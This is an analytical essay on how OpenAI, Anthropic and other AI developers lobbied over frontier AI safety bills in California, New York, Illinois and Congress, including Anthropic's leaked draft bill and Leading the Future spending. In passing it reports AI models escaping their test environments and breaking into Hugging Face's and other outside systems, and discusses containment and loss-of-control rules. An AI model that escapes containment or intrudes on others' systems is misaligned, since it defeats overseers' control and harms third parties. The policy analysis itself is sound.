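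OpenAI was trying to substitute a weaker rule for SB 53, so this wasn't a tactical endorsement. The attempt is consistent with all three types, because OpenAI never said whether it preferred SB 53 as written to no law at all. Accommodation is probably the best description, since Congress had recently dropped the moratorium on state AI laws, and a company that expected some California law had good reason to ask for the mildest version.

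Anthropic backed SB 53 in the last days of the session, and the governor's office announced its signing on September 29 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Because the bill could pass, the endorsement fits type 1 and is strong evidence against types 2 and 3. Anthropic may still have preferred a light bill to a stricter one, but it had asked for liability the year before, so SB 53 was at least weaker than what the company had proposed.

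Meta called the new law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation after Newsom had signed it. Praise could no longer affect the bill by then, so a developer could have said this whether or not its support was sincere.

### How New York's law lost its audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with an audit requirement. The requirement was dropped after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterward, which gives companies another chance to change a bill that has already passed. The amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, though New York kept its shorter reporting deadline. Developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents, but no outsider has to check that they follow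 the framework.

This is replacement by a weaker rule, and it worked better than OpenAI's appeal to federal law seems to have worked in 2024. It didn't require companies to recommend anything stricter or the governor to veto a bill. Because the state still got a law, the loss of the stricter rule is easier to overlook.

The three types don't help much here, because developers of any type might prefer the rewritten act to the original, and the negotiations were private, so nobody can attribute the missing clause to a particular company. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* gives one clue to how OpenAI regarded the result. It described a campaign for state laws on AI safety "that the industry can live with", and reported that Lehane counted California and New York as successes.

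### Illinois and the audit clause

Illinois legislators put audits back with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors each year to check whether they follow their published plans. Three technology trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) opposed the bill, arguing that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or standard safety rules yet.

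OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of the bill, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This is the most informative thing OpenAI did in any of the fights over these four bills, because a company that wanted the bill to fail could easily have stayed silent while the trade groups argued against audits, as they were already doing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a past critic of OpenAI, told Politico that the endorsement had pleasantly surprised him.

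Later amendments to the bill clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should cover and how developers could protect proprietary information. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, these amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The audit requirement stayed in the bill, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, after a unanimous House vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

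For OpenAI and Anthropic, this fits type 1, and it counts against the idea that either company wanted no binding rules anywhere. It doesn't quite rule out type 3, because a company may support a bill that it expects to pass anyway. SB 315 also wouldn't cost a large developer much. Its maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, or 0.006 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation. That is up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to develop, and far more for a larger one.

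OpenAI's record in Illinois is also mixed. It had earlier supported a bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called the blanket support an oversight and said OpenAI had never favored the shield. If so, OpenAI endorsed the bill without supporting one of its most important provisions, and legislators could not have known that at the time.

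The positions of Google, Meta and Microsoft on SB 315 are harder to determine. Google and Meta have been members of NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but a trade group's testimony doesn't show which members asked for it or whether any disagreed. A legislator would have had to ask each company directly to learn its position.

### Reverse federalism

By May 2026 OpenAI was calling its new approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they add up to a national standard that Congress can then adopt. Politico called this a backup strategy for an industry whose preferred federal legislation was making no progress. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would write SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into national rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

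This is close to the opposite of OpenAI's argument in 2024, when the company treated state action as an obstacle to good federal law. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, also thinks that such laws make action by Congress more likely. Anyone who believes this has little reason to oppose a tolerable state bill while waiting for a federal law. The earlier type 1 company, for example, values a federal law at 100 and a state law at 40. If Congress has a one-in-ten chance of acting and the state law doesn't reduce that chance, supporting the state law is worth 46 on average and holding out is worth 10. Even if Congress has a one-in-two chance, the figures are 70 and 50.

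Reverse federalism is also a way to limit what states do. Lehane's July 15 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), listed three elements that every state law should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond them and wrote that states shouldn't manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. OpenAI was therefore offering to support a state bill that resembled the existing laws. A legislator with a stricter bill, such as one that let the state block a release, could expect resistance.

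### Asking for a stricter SB 53

Later that month, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although no California rule required it to. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it leads to injury or certain other harms. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

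On August 21, about five weeks after Lehane's warning about policy creep, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

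The request was specific enough that a legislator could have turned it into a bill and asked OpenAI to testify, which counts in its favor. But OpenAI made it only ten days before August 31, the deadline for California's legislature to pass bills in even-numbered years. An amendment was unlikely in that time, though not impossible, and a company commits itself to little by making a request that nobody can act on until the next session.

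OpenAI also had less to lose from the new rules than some rivals. It said it had already spent heavily on stronger security and accepted delays to its research, so a law would mostly require competitors to do the same. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said the cost of compliance could create a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might be needed anyway. SB 53 applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so small startups would avoid that cost unless legislators widened the law. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't.

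If the request was sincere, OpenAI preferred a stricter state law to the existing one, which rules out type 3 on this subject. The competitive motive doesn't weaken that conclusion. It is still uncertain whether OpenAI would work for the amendment once a legislator introduced it.

### Four bills in September

On September 9 OpenAI went further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills:

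- **SB 813** sets up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405** sets standards for AI auditors, including rules on independence.
- **SB 1119** would require age checks, parental controls and other protections for children who use companion chatbots.
- **AB 1864** would make suppliers of synthetic genes, and of the equipment for making them, follow federal screening standards.

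All four bills OpenAI endorsed had already passed the legislature. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the endorsement. He signed them only hours after it, so OpenAI's support can hardly have helped those two. Anthropic had endorsed them a month earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, when the legislature was still working on them. The other two bills were awaiting Newsom's decision, so OpenAI's endorsement could at least have made a difference to them.

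The wording of the post matters more than the timing. Lehane wrote, "Until Congress acts, states should continue to move to fill the vacuum." On SB 813, he said OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, but that California could set the rules in the meantime. The 2024 letter had no such explicit fallback. He also wrote that making state laws consistent didn't mean "freezing requirements in place", which was a noticeable change from July.

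The statement is type 1, but OpenAI's conduct supports that classification less strongly, because two of the four bills needed no help and the federal law that OpenAI wanted by December was very unlikely to pass. Legislators can still hold OpenAI to the post. If the company tells a state committee in 2027 to wait for Congress, the committee can quote Lehane's sentence in response.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

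Lehane wrote that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of the four bills before and had reconsidered after a recent jump in what AI models can do. The August request fits this explanation well, because OpenAI's models had done something the law didn't cover and the company asked for a law that would cover it. A company that only wanted good publicity could have asked for something vaguer.

The break-in can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 by May, two months earlier. Political pressure explains that step better. An attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI had failed, and three of the largest states either had a frontier law or were about to pass one. If a company couldn't prevent state laws, its next best option was to make them alike.

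By the end of the summer, OpenAI was also under pressure from Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who had written to it with questions about the July incidents. OpenAI answered on August 31. In a published reply, his office called the answer insufficient, complained that the company hadn't released its logs, and found evidence of significant security errors. Asking for regulation helps a company in that position look responsible, whether or not it wants the regulation.

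The third possibility is that OpenAI never held its earlier position very firmly. In 2024 it said that states shouldn't oversee protections against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It now says it supports SB 53, which covers plans for managing the same dangers. In a July 2026 post, Lehane praised the three state laws but still warned states to stay out of national security. SB 1047 did give the state more power than those laws do, so OpenAI's positions don't flatly contradict each other. But the principle that the federal government should handle frontier safety can't have been as important to OpenAI as it appeared in 2024.

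In all its documents from 2024 to 2026, OpenAI favored a single set of rules. It first wanted Congress to write them, then wanted California to accept European or federal ones, and finally wanted the states to copy each other. The appeal to federal authority looks like a means to that end, and OpenAI dropped it when it stopped working. The failure in Washington probably started the change, and the events of July then pushed the company to ask for more than it otherwise would have.

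This makes OpenAI's 2024 letter look a little more sincere than it did at the time. A company that mainly wants uniform rules could sincerely prefer a federal law and fear a strict law in one state (type 2). But the federal bills OpenAI named in 2024 had no binding rules for developers, and its two proposals in 2025 would have let it satisfy regulators mostly through commitments it had chosen itself. Type 3 still seems more likely for OpenAI in 2024, by perhaps three to two, though type 1 fits better by September 2026.

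Anthropic changed its position too, but it had said in advance that it might. In August 2024 it had misgivings about SB 1047's audits and argued against detailed rules, but said such rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew more about what worked. Two years later it supported audits in Illinois. Because Anthropic made that forecast before it knew which way the politics would go, it is more believable that it changed its position because of what it had learned. OpenAI made no such forecast in 2024. It said AI, like the telephone, needed to be regulated mainly by the federal government.

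A frontier safety bill under consideration in Massachusetts may provide better evidence about OpenAI. In September Lehane wrote that the company also supported the bill's independent audits. New York's legislature had voted for audits too, but they were removed in private negotiations. If the same thing starts to happen in Massachusetts, OpenAI can object while there is still time to save the audits, or it can accept their removal and praise the rest of the bill.

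## Whether private drafts and political money match public positions

Developers wrote their letters on the state bills knowing that others would read them. In Washington, companies also send lawmakers draft language in confidence, and some companies and executives pay to influence elections. A developer that praises strict rules in public but wants lax ones has to reveal that preference to someone eventually, and it is likely to do so through private drafts or political spending. In 2026, outsiders saw one such draft, from Anthropic, and an expensive election campaign that OpenAI's president was helping to fund.

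### What the five developers ask for in public

This table condenses the comparison that Pielemeier and colleagues made of the companies' main policy statements.

| Company | Blocking a release | Audits | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent evaluators, some of them randomly assigned | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal |
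| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing center, with no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits in every state law | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Yearly, by established audit firms | No explicit position |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator would license models and the data centers that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing | No explicit position, though it has criticized the current patchwork of rules |
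| Meta | No review before release, but the government could examine partly trained models | Not mentioned | None recorded |

Some of these positions are weaker than they appear. Google would have auditors at first check only whether a company had followed its own process, and it wants procedural protections for audited companies. Microsoft's statement is three years old.

Meta has promised the least, so its private documents are the least likely to contradict its public positions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead, and a confidential Meta memo making the same argument would be consistent with that. A leaked memo opposing strict rules would reveal a mismatch only at a company that has publicly asked for them. An office that punished every mismatch would therefore favor companies that promise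 little.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and stop a model

Critics judged Anthropic's draft mainly against the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, the Commerce Department would license the organizations that evaluate the largest developers. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their planned tests and methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that each of these developers would then pick a licensed evaluator, which would report on the developer's safety practices every six months. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce would have to revoke the license of an evaluator that approved inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of losing a license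 matters because the bill shields evaluators from nearly all lawsuits.

The procedure for stopping a model, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the government act first and argue later:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand unless the danger is too urgent.
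2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days at a time.
4. Only at this point can a federal court in Washington, D.C., review the Secretary's judgment. The judge may overturn the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have decided differently.

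Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

A developer could lose a model for six weeks before any court could consider whether the Secretary was right about the risk, though it could bring a constitutional challenge sooner. That is a lot of power for one official, but the bill would also bar everyone else in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

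The bill has its own weaknesses. A developer counts as "very large" only if both its spending and its revenue are high. King points out that a company could therefore spend well over $10 billion on research and still escape the licensed evaluators because it had nothing to sell yet. Commerce could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but never lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

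Still, two people who later criticized Anthropic's draft liked this bill. Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King, although he had judged the sponsors' June draft worse than nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it meaningfully better than the June draft. Both knew that the bill would override some state laws, so their later criticism of Anthropic's draft wasn't an objection to all preemption.

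### The draft that Politico published

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough. He said developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that the draft was real, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the framework Anthropic had published in June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

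The spokesperson's statement can be checked against the framework itself, in which Anthropic (2026) set out its public requests.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's public framework (June) | Anthropic's private draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the license | Government should publish standards and explore licensing | Evaluators register with Commerce, with no standards or licensing |
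| Blocking a model | Commerce suspends it, then a court reviews the order | Several options, including direct agency orders and lawsuits | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | In line with California's SB 53 | Same figures as the FRONTIER Act |
| State laws displaced | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk | None, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Same three subjects, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

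The draft departed furthest from the public framework on evaluators. The framework warned that companies would shop around for the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign some at random. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim reported Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers would also choose and pay their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, so some of that competition would exist there too. But an evaluator that was too lenient could lose its license.

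Licensing was a familiar idea at Anthropic. King notes that its co-founder Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed in 2023 that the government license private AI regulators.

The draft's rules for blocking a model are harder to call a contradiction, because the framework had listed lawsuits as one way to keep an agency from abusing its power. But the framework would have let the agency act when an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the draft, Commerce would have to show that the risk was imminent and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the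 model in use.

If the government can suspend a model before a court agrees, a developer may lose weeks of business over a false alarm, but if the court must agree first, the public is exposed to a possibly dangerous model while the judge decides. If a suspension would cost $2 billion in lost business and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, suspending first is worth it when the chance of a catastrophe during the court's deliberation is above 2 percent.

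The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft also drew criticism, but its numbers were no weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. The draft did list fewer sources of harm than the FRONTIER Act, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. A model could break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, without meeting either threshold.

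Both bills would preempt the same kinds of state law and leave child-safety rules alone. Anthropic's draft went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model. Stanciuc reported that the draft also barred other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause.

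Commerce could never have set its own standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe enough. Only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic, said that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Anthropic's framework had similarly proposed keeping guidance current and having an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules covered.

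The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other places. Hashim said it had good rules on developers' security and ways to deal with both models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The last matches Anthropic's public framework, which lists automated research as one of four main risks. Mowshowitz also found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but thought its preemption so broad that the draft was "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

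Critics largely agreed about the text and explained it in similar ways. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Hashim read it as the work of a company that a capricious administration had already targeted. If they are right, Anthropic wanted protection from officials it distrusted. That motive would be selfish, but the fear behind it would be reasonable, since a company can believe its technology is dangerous and still not want this particular government to control it.

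### What Anthropic said afterward

By October 19, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino had published a reply. He said congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like in law. He called the draft's preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

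He defended the rest more firmly. He said the harm threshold came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider it. Because the power to halt a model was substantial, he argued, courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power when needed. He compared the procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an advanced AI system might be permanent. He added that even workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He took the risk of political abuse seriously. He said the government could already, in practice, force a company to withdraw a model, and had done so with Anthropic's Fable 5 in a way he thought was terrible. He preferred a formal power that the government could use at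 once and a company could quickly challenge.

In the reply, Cimino also explained part of the weakness, writing that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't constrain state or federal regulation. Anthropic may therefore have written the draft partly for those members.

Amodei joined the argument later in October. Calvin had listed nine of the company's actions that he thought were at odds with its message, including the draft bill and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents of Claude hacking outside systems, an explanation the company later walked back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled both matters better and took responsibility for them. He also listed decisions that had improved safety at a commercial cost, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse.

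In early December, according to EconoTimes, he said that his team had exceeded its task and that the document, which he hadn't read, was less than a formal bill.

Anthropic's explanation changed considerably in under eight weeks. First a spokesperson said the draft represented the company's framework. Then Cimino withdrew one part of it, and finally Amodei said the people who wrote it had gone beyond what he wanted. This could be an honest company learning of its mistake as senior people read the text and the criticism, or a company retreating after being caught asking for a weak law.

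In Amodei's view, the draft's preemption was too broad and federal law should mainly be a floor, which would let states add stricter rules even on testing, evaluator licensing and reporting. The June framework would have let federal law displace state law on those subjects, provided the federal rules were strong enough. Anthropic's public position has therefore moved toward its critics, and the revised draft that Cimino promised will show whether its private position has too.

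### A Senate bill with better odds

Another report about Anthropic may be more damaging than the leak, but it is much harder to interpret. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, were working on an AI safety bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who called the bill the only viable option before 2027. A majority leader can schedule a vote on his own bill, so that fall it was probably the federal safety rule with the best chance of passing.

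The senators were then close to proposing the bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Newsquawk (2026) headline that cited Punchbowl's sources. The headline didn't specify the disagreements. Anthropic might have objected that the bill was too weak, that it would override too many state laws, or that it gave the government too much power over models. The first two objections would fit its public position, and the third would fit the leaked draft. The sources were anonymous and may have wanted someone to blame for the delay.

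If the account is accurate, it shows that one developer's private objections could stop a bill the Senate's leader supported. A company with that much influence can block a bill without praising an alternative that can't pass.

### OpenAI's president and Leading the Future

OpenAI promotes state safety laws as a route to a national standard, but its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that seeks to override state AI laws. A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that super PACs backed by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to promote a national framework.

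Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect members of Congress who support lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That figure is the whole group's budget, so it doesn't show how much Brockman contributed or whether OpenAI contributed at all.

Brockman's donations are personal, and a company can fairly say that it doesn't control how its staff spend their salaries. That defense is weaker when the donor is a co-founder who helps run the company than when the donor is an engineer. If Brockman speaks for OpenAI when he signs a memo about AI policy, as he and Altman did in November, a legislator can reasonably care which AI policies he pays to promote.

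Brockman's super PAC conflicts with OpenAI's public position less than it first appears, because both the super PAC and the company want federal law to replace the patchwork of state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology found that preemption is the most fully developed part of OpenAI's federal blueprint.

OpenAI and the super PAC's candidates may disagree about what the federal law should contain. OpenAI's blueprint includes the Illinois audits, and members of Congress who owe their seats partly to a campaign for lighter regulation seem less likely to vote for those audits. But a federal law that copied Illinois's rules and barred states from going further would still be lighter than the FRONTIER Act, and both OpenAI and some of the candidates might be happy with it.

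Stan argues that OpenAI's positions stop contradicting each other once one adds its request for mandatory federal rules. The constant, in Stan's account, is "who holds the pen", meaning that the company will work with a state legislature, Congress or a regulator as long as it can help write the rules. This fits OpenAI's record, but it would also fit almost any company that lobbies. Stan's theory would be more convincing if OpenAI had turned down a rule it liked because somebody else had written it.

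Leading the Future had announced its spending plans by February 2026, months before OpenAI asked California for a stricter law in August. Brockman's donations before the summer show what he wanted then. He may have changed his mind after the company's models broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI says it changed its mind on several bills. Any donations since September would be harder to reconcile with the company's current position than earlier ones.

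OpenAI's own lobbying may be a better guide than its president's donations. In Massachusetts, it opposed the AI language in an economic development bill that Anthropic supported, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google opposed the language too. Yet Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported the bill's audits. A company can support one clause and oppose the rest, but OpenAI can't attribute its own lobbying to an executive's private politics.

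### Anthropic's money and its earlier lobbying

Anthropic put company money on the other side, pledging $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, an advocacy group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules. Leading the Future's planned budget was more than six times that amount, though it came from several donors.

The donation matches what Anthropic says in public, and a company that wanted no safety law would be unlikely to make it. It is weaker evidence about which law Anthropic wanted. Candidates who favor safety rules might well prefer the FRONTIER Act to the draft that Anthropic was circulating in the fall. If so, the company was helping to elect people who would reject its proposal.

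Anthropic's private lobbying had matched its public position before. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company was urging members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. This annoyed White House officials at a time when other AI companies wanted closer ties with the government. Because Anthropic took a political risk in private, its lobbying is stronger evidence of sincerity than a press release.

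The 2025 bill offered no federal safety standard in exchange for overriding state laws, so Anthropic could oppose it and still be willing to trade those laws for a modest federal standard. The 2026 draft is the first good evidence of what the company would have accepted in such a trade, which was less than its framework had led people to expect.

### What disclosure records reveal and omit

Neither mismatch would have been easy to find in lobbying reports. Companies that lobby Congress file a report every three months listing their total spending, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The reports don't have to show which side a company took or include the language it proposed, as with ExxonMobil's filings on carbon pricing.

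Lobbying reports would have been nearly useless for learning about Anthropic's draft. The reports for July through September were due on October 20, four days after Politico's story. A draft has no bill number until a member introduces it, so a company can describe its work on one with a phrase as vague as "AI safety legislation". The public learned the draft's contents because somebody gave it to a reporter.

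A super PAC must name its larger donors in its campaign filings, along with the date and amount of each donation and the employer of any individual donor. Readers can therefore tell Brockman's money from OpenAI's and see whether he gave before or after the company changed its position. The filings don't show why he gave or whether anyone at OpenAI asked him to.

Political donations can also be hard to trace. Advocacy nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors, and when such a group gives to a super PAC, the filing may show only the group's name. Anthropic publicized its gift to Public First, but a company can often stay anonymous if it prefers. A donation made in the last two weeks before an election may not appear in a filing until after people have voted.

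Even complete filings reveal little about which policies donors want. A super PAC whose donors care only about a candidate's position on AI can attack that candidate over immigration or taxes in an advertisement that never mentions AI. A legislator trying to learn what a donor wants from Congress would have to look at which candidates the group helped, and most of them will have taken positions on dozens of other subjects too.

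### Deceit, poor coordination or an opening offer

A company whose private requests differ from its public statements might be lying or bargaining, or its policy staff and chief executive might want different things. People have explained Anthropic's draft in all three ways.

Poor coordination is plausible, since Amodei says he never read the text. Innocent mistakes should help the company in some places and hurt it in others. Hashim describes four features that favored developers compared with the FRONTIER Act (unlicensed evaluators, the court procedure, the bar on state suspensions and the lack of any power to update standards) and three that went the other way, on security, containment and automated research. If each of the seven had been equally likely to go either way, four or more would have favored developers half the time, so the count isn't suspicious. But the four matter more, because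 they determine whether anyone could make a developer obey the rest of the rules.

Bargaining is plausible too, and people in Washington expect drafts to change. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected to the preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, and the sponsors narrowed it before introducing the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Peters said he had supported the first draft so that they could develop a better bill, according to Obernolte's office. But the sponsors had published their draft and invited criticism, whereas Anthropic showed its draft to a few offices and announced changes only after the draft leaked.

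A weak opening offer is also a strange tactic for a company that wants strict rules. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, skeptical lawmakers want a 3, and the two sides settle halfway between their opening positions. A developer that wants a 7 gets a 5 if it asks for a 7, but only a 4 if it asks for a 5. Opening low makes sense only if the lawmakers would refuse to discuss anything stricter, which is roughly what Cimino suggested about some members of Congress. Mowshowitz understood that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but he still thought Anthropic's choice of this one as a starting point was a bad sign.

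Deceit is the hardest explanation to prove, because it requires showing that the people who made the public promises knew the private request was weaker. If Amodei hadn't read the draft, as he said, that clears him but not necessarily his staff. The spokesperson's claim that the draft represented the framework was inaccurate on evaluators, but the spokesperson may have been repeating what the policy team believed.

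For OpenAI, the bargaining explanation doesn't really apply, because a donation to a super PAC isn't an offer that Congress can accept or amend. Brockman and the company may want different things, or they may want the same national law and be using different methods to get it. The donations would be evidence of deceit only if OpenAI's leaders had agreed to praise state laws while Brockman paid to remove them, and a campaign filing can't show whether such an agreement exists.

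Neither case fits the definition of a tactical endorsement very well. Anthropic's draft would have made outside evaluation mandatory under federal law, so it looks more like an attempt to get a weaker law than to get none. Leading the Future also wants a national framework, though a light one. A legislator who checks only whether a developer secretly prefers the status quo would miss both cases.

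## Tests a legislative office can apply

An office that has to vote on a bill in three weeks can write to the company to ask for its second choice and publish the reply, rather than wait for somebody to leak the company's draft. Companies rarely mention a second choice in press releases, but it is awkward for them to ignore a direct question about it from the bill's author.

Six questions cover most of what an office needs to know. As before, a type 1 company accepts the passable rule as second best, a type 2 company wants the stronger rule but thinks the passable one is worse than no rule, and a type 3 company wants neither.

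| Question | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you support this bill if the stronger rule fails? | Yes, perhaps after a set date | No, and it can say why | No, or it avoids the question |
| Which provisions do you oppose, and what text would you accept? | Gives a short list | Names the clause that makes the bill worse than nothing | Keeps adding objections, or asks for changes that empty the bill |
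| Have you drafted the stronger rule, or spent money or effort on it? | Yes | Yes | As little as looks respectable |
| Did you endorse it only when this bill gained ground? | Usually not | Sometimes | Often |
| Do your trade groups say the same? | Yes, or the company dissents in public | They may fight the bill but support the stronger rule | They oppose both |
| Will you follow the stronger standard now? | Yes, where one company can do so alone | Yes, where one company can do so alone | Only where it already does |

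### Getting answers that commit the company

When the office asks a company about its fallback, it should name the bill and a date. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI would continue to work with states in the absence of federal legislation. That sounds like type 1, but the Illinois bill OpenAI was backing at the time was SB 3444, which had the liability shield. A company can promise to support state rules in general and then choose the state rule it likes. The office should also ask whether the company will write to the governor, because supporting a bill in committee carries little risk for the company if a veto is likely.

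A company can answer yes and still prefer a federal law. Akerman reported that even Didech, SB 315's House sponsor, acknowledged that federal action would be preferable.

The office should ask the company for all its objections to the text at once, and for the changes that would be enough to win its support. Otherwise the company can raise a new objection each time the author fixes an old one. A type 3 company can also imitate type 2 by objecting to a clause the author can't drop. The office can test this by offering to fix the clause and seeing whether the company changes its position.

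A company can also point to another bill it would accept. In Illinois, Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and made them liable if their models seriously harmed a child. Both bills were before the same legislature, so anyone could check which was stricter. However, experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so this wasn't a very demanding test of Anthropic.

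A company that has drafted the stronger rule should be able to send the office a copy. The office should read it closely, because the draft may be weaker than the rule the company describes in its speeches. Only a few congressional offices saw Anthropic's federal draft before it leaked, but others could have asked for it. A company can make its support look sincere with a small donation or a draft that no member has agreed to introduce. The office can compare these efforts with what the company spends fighting the present bill.

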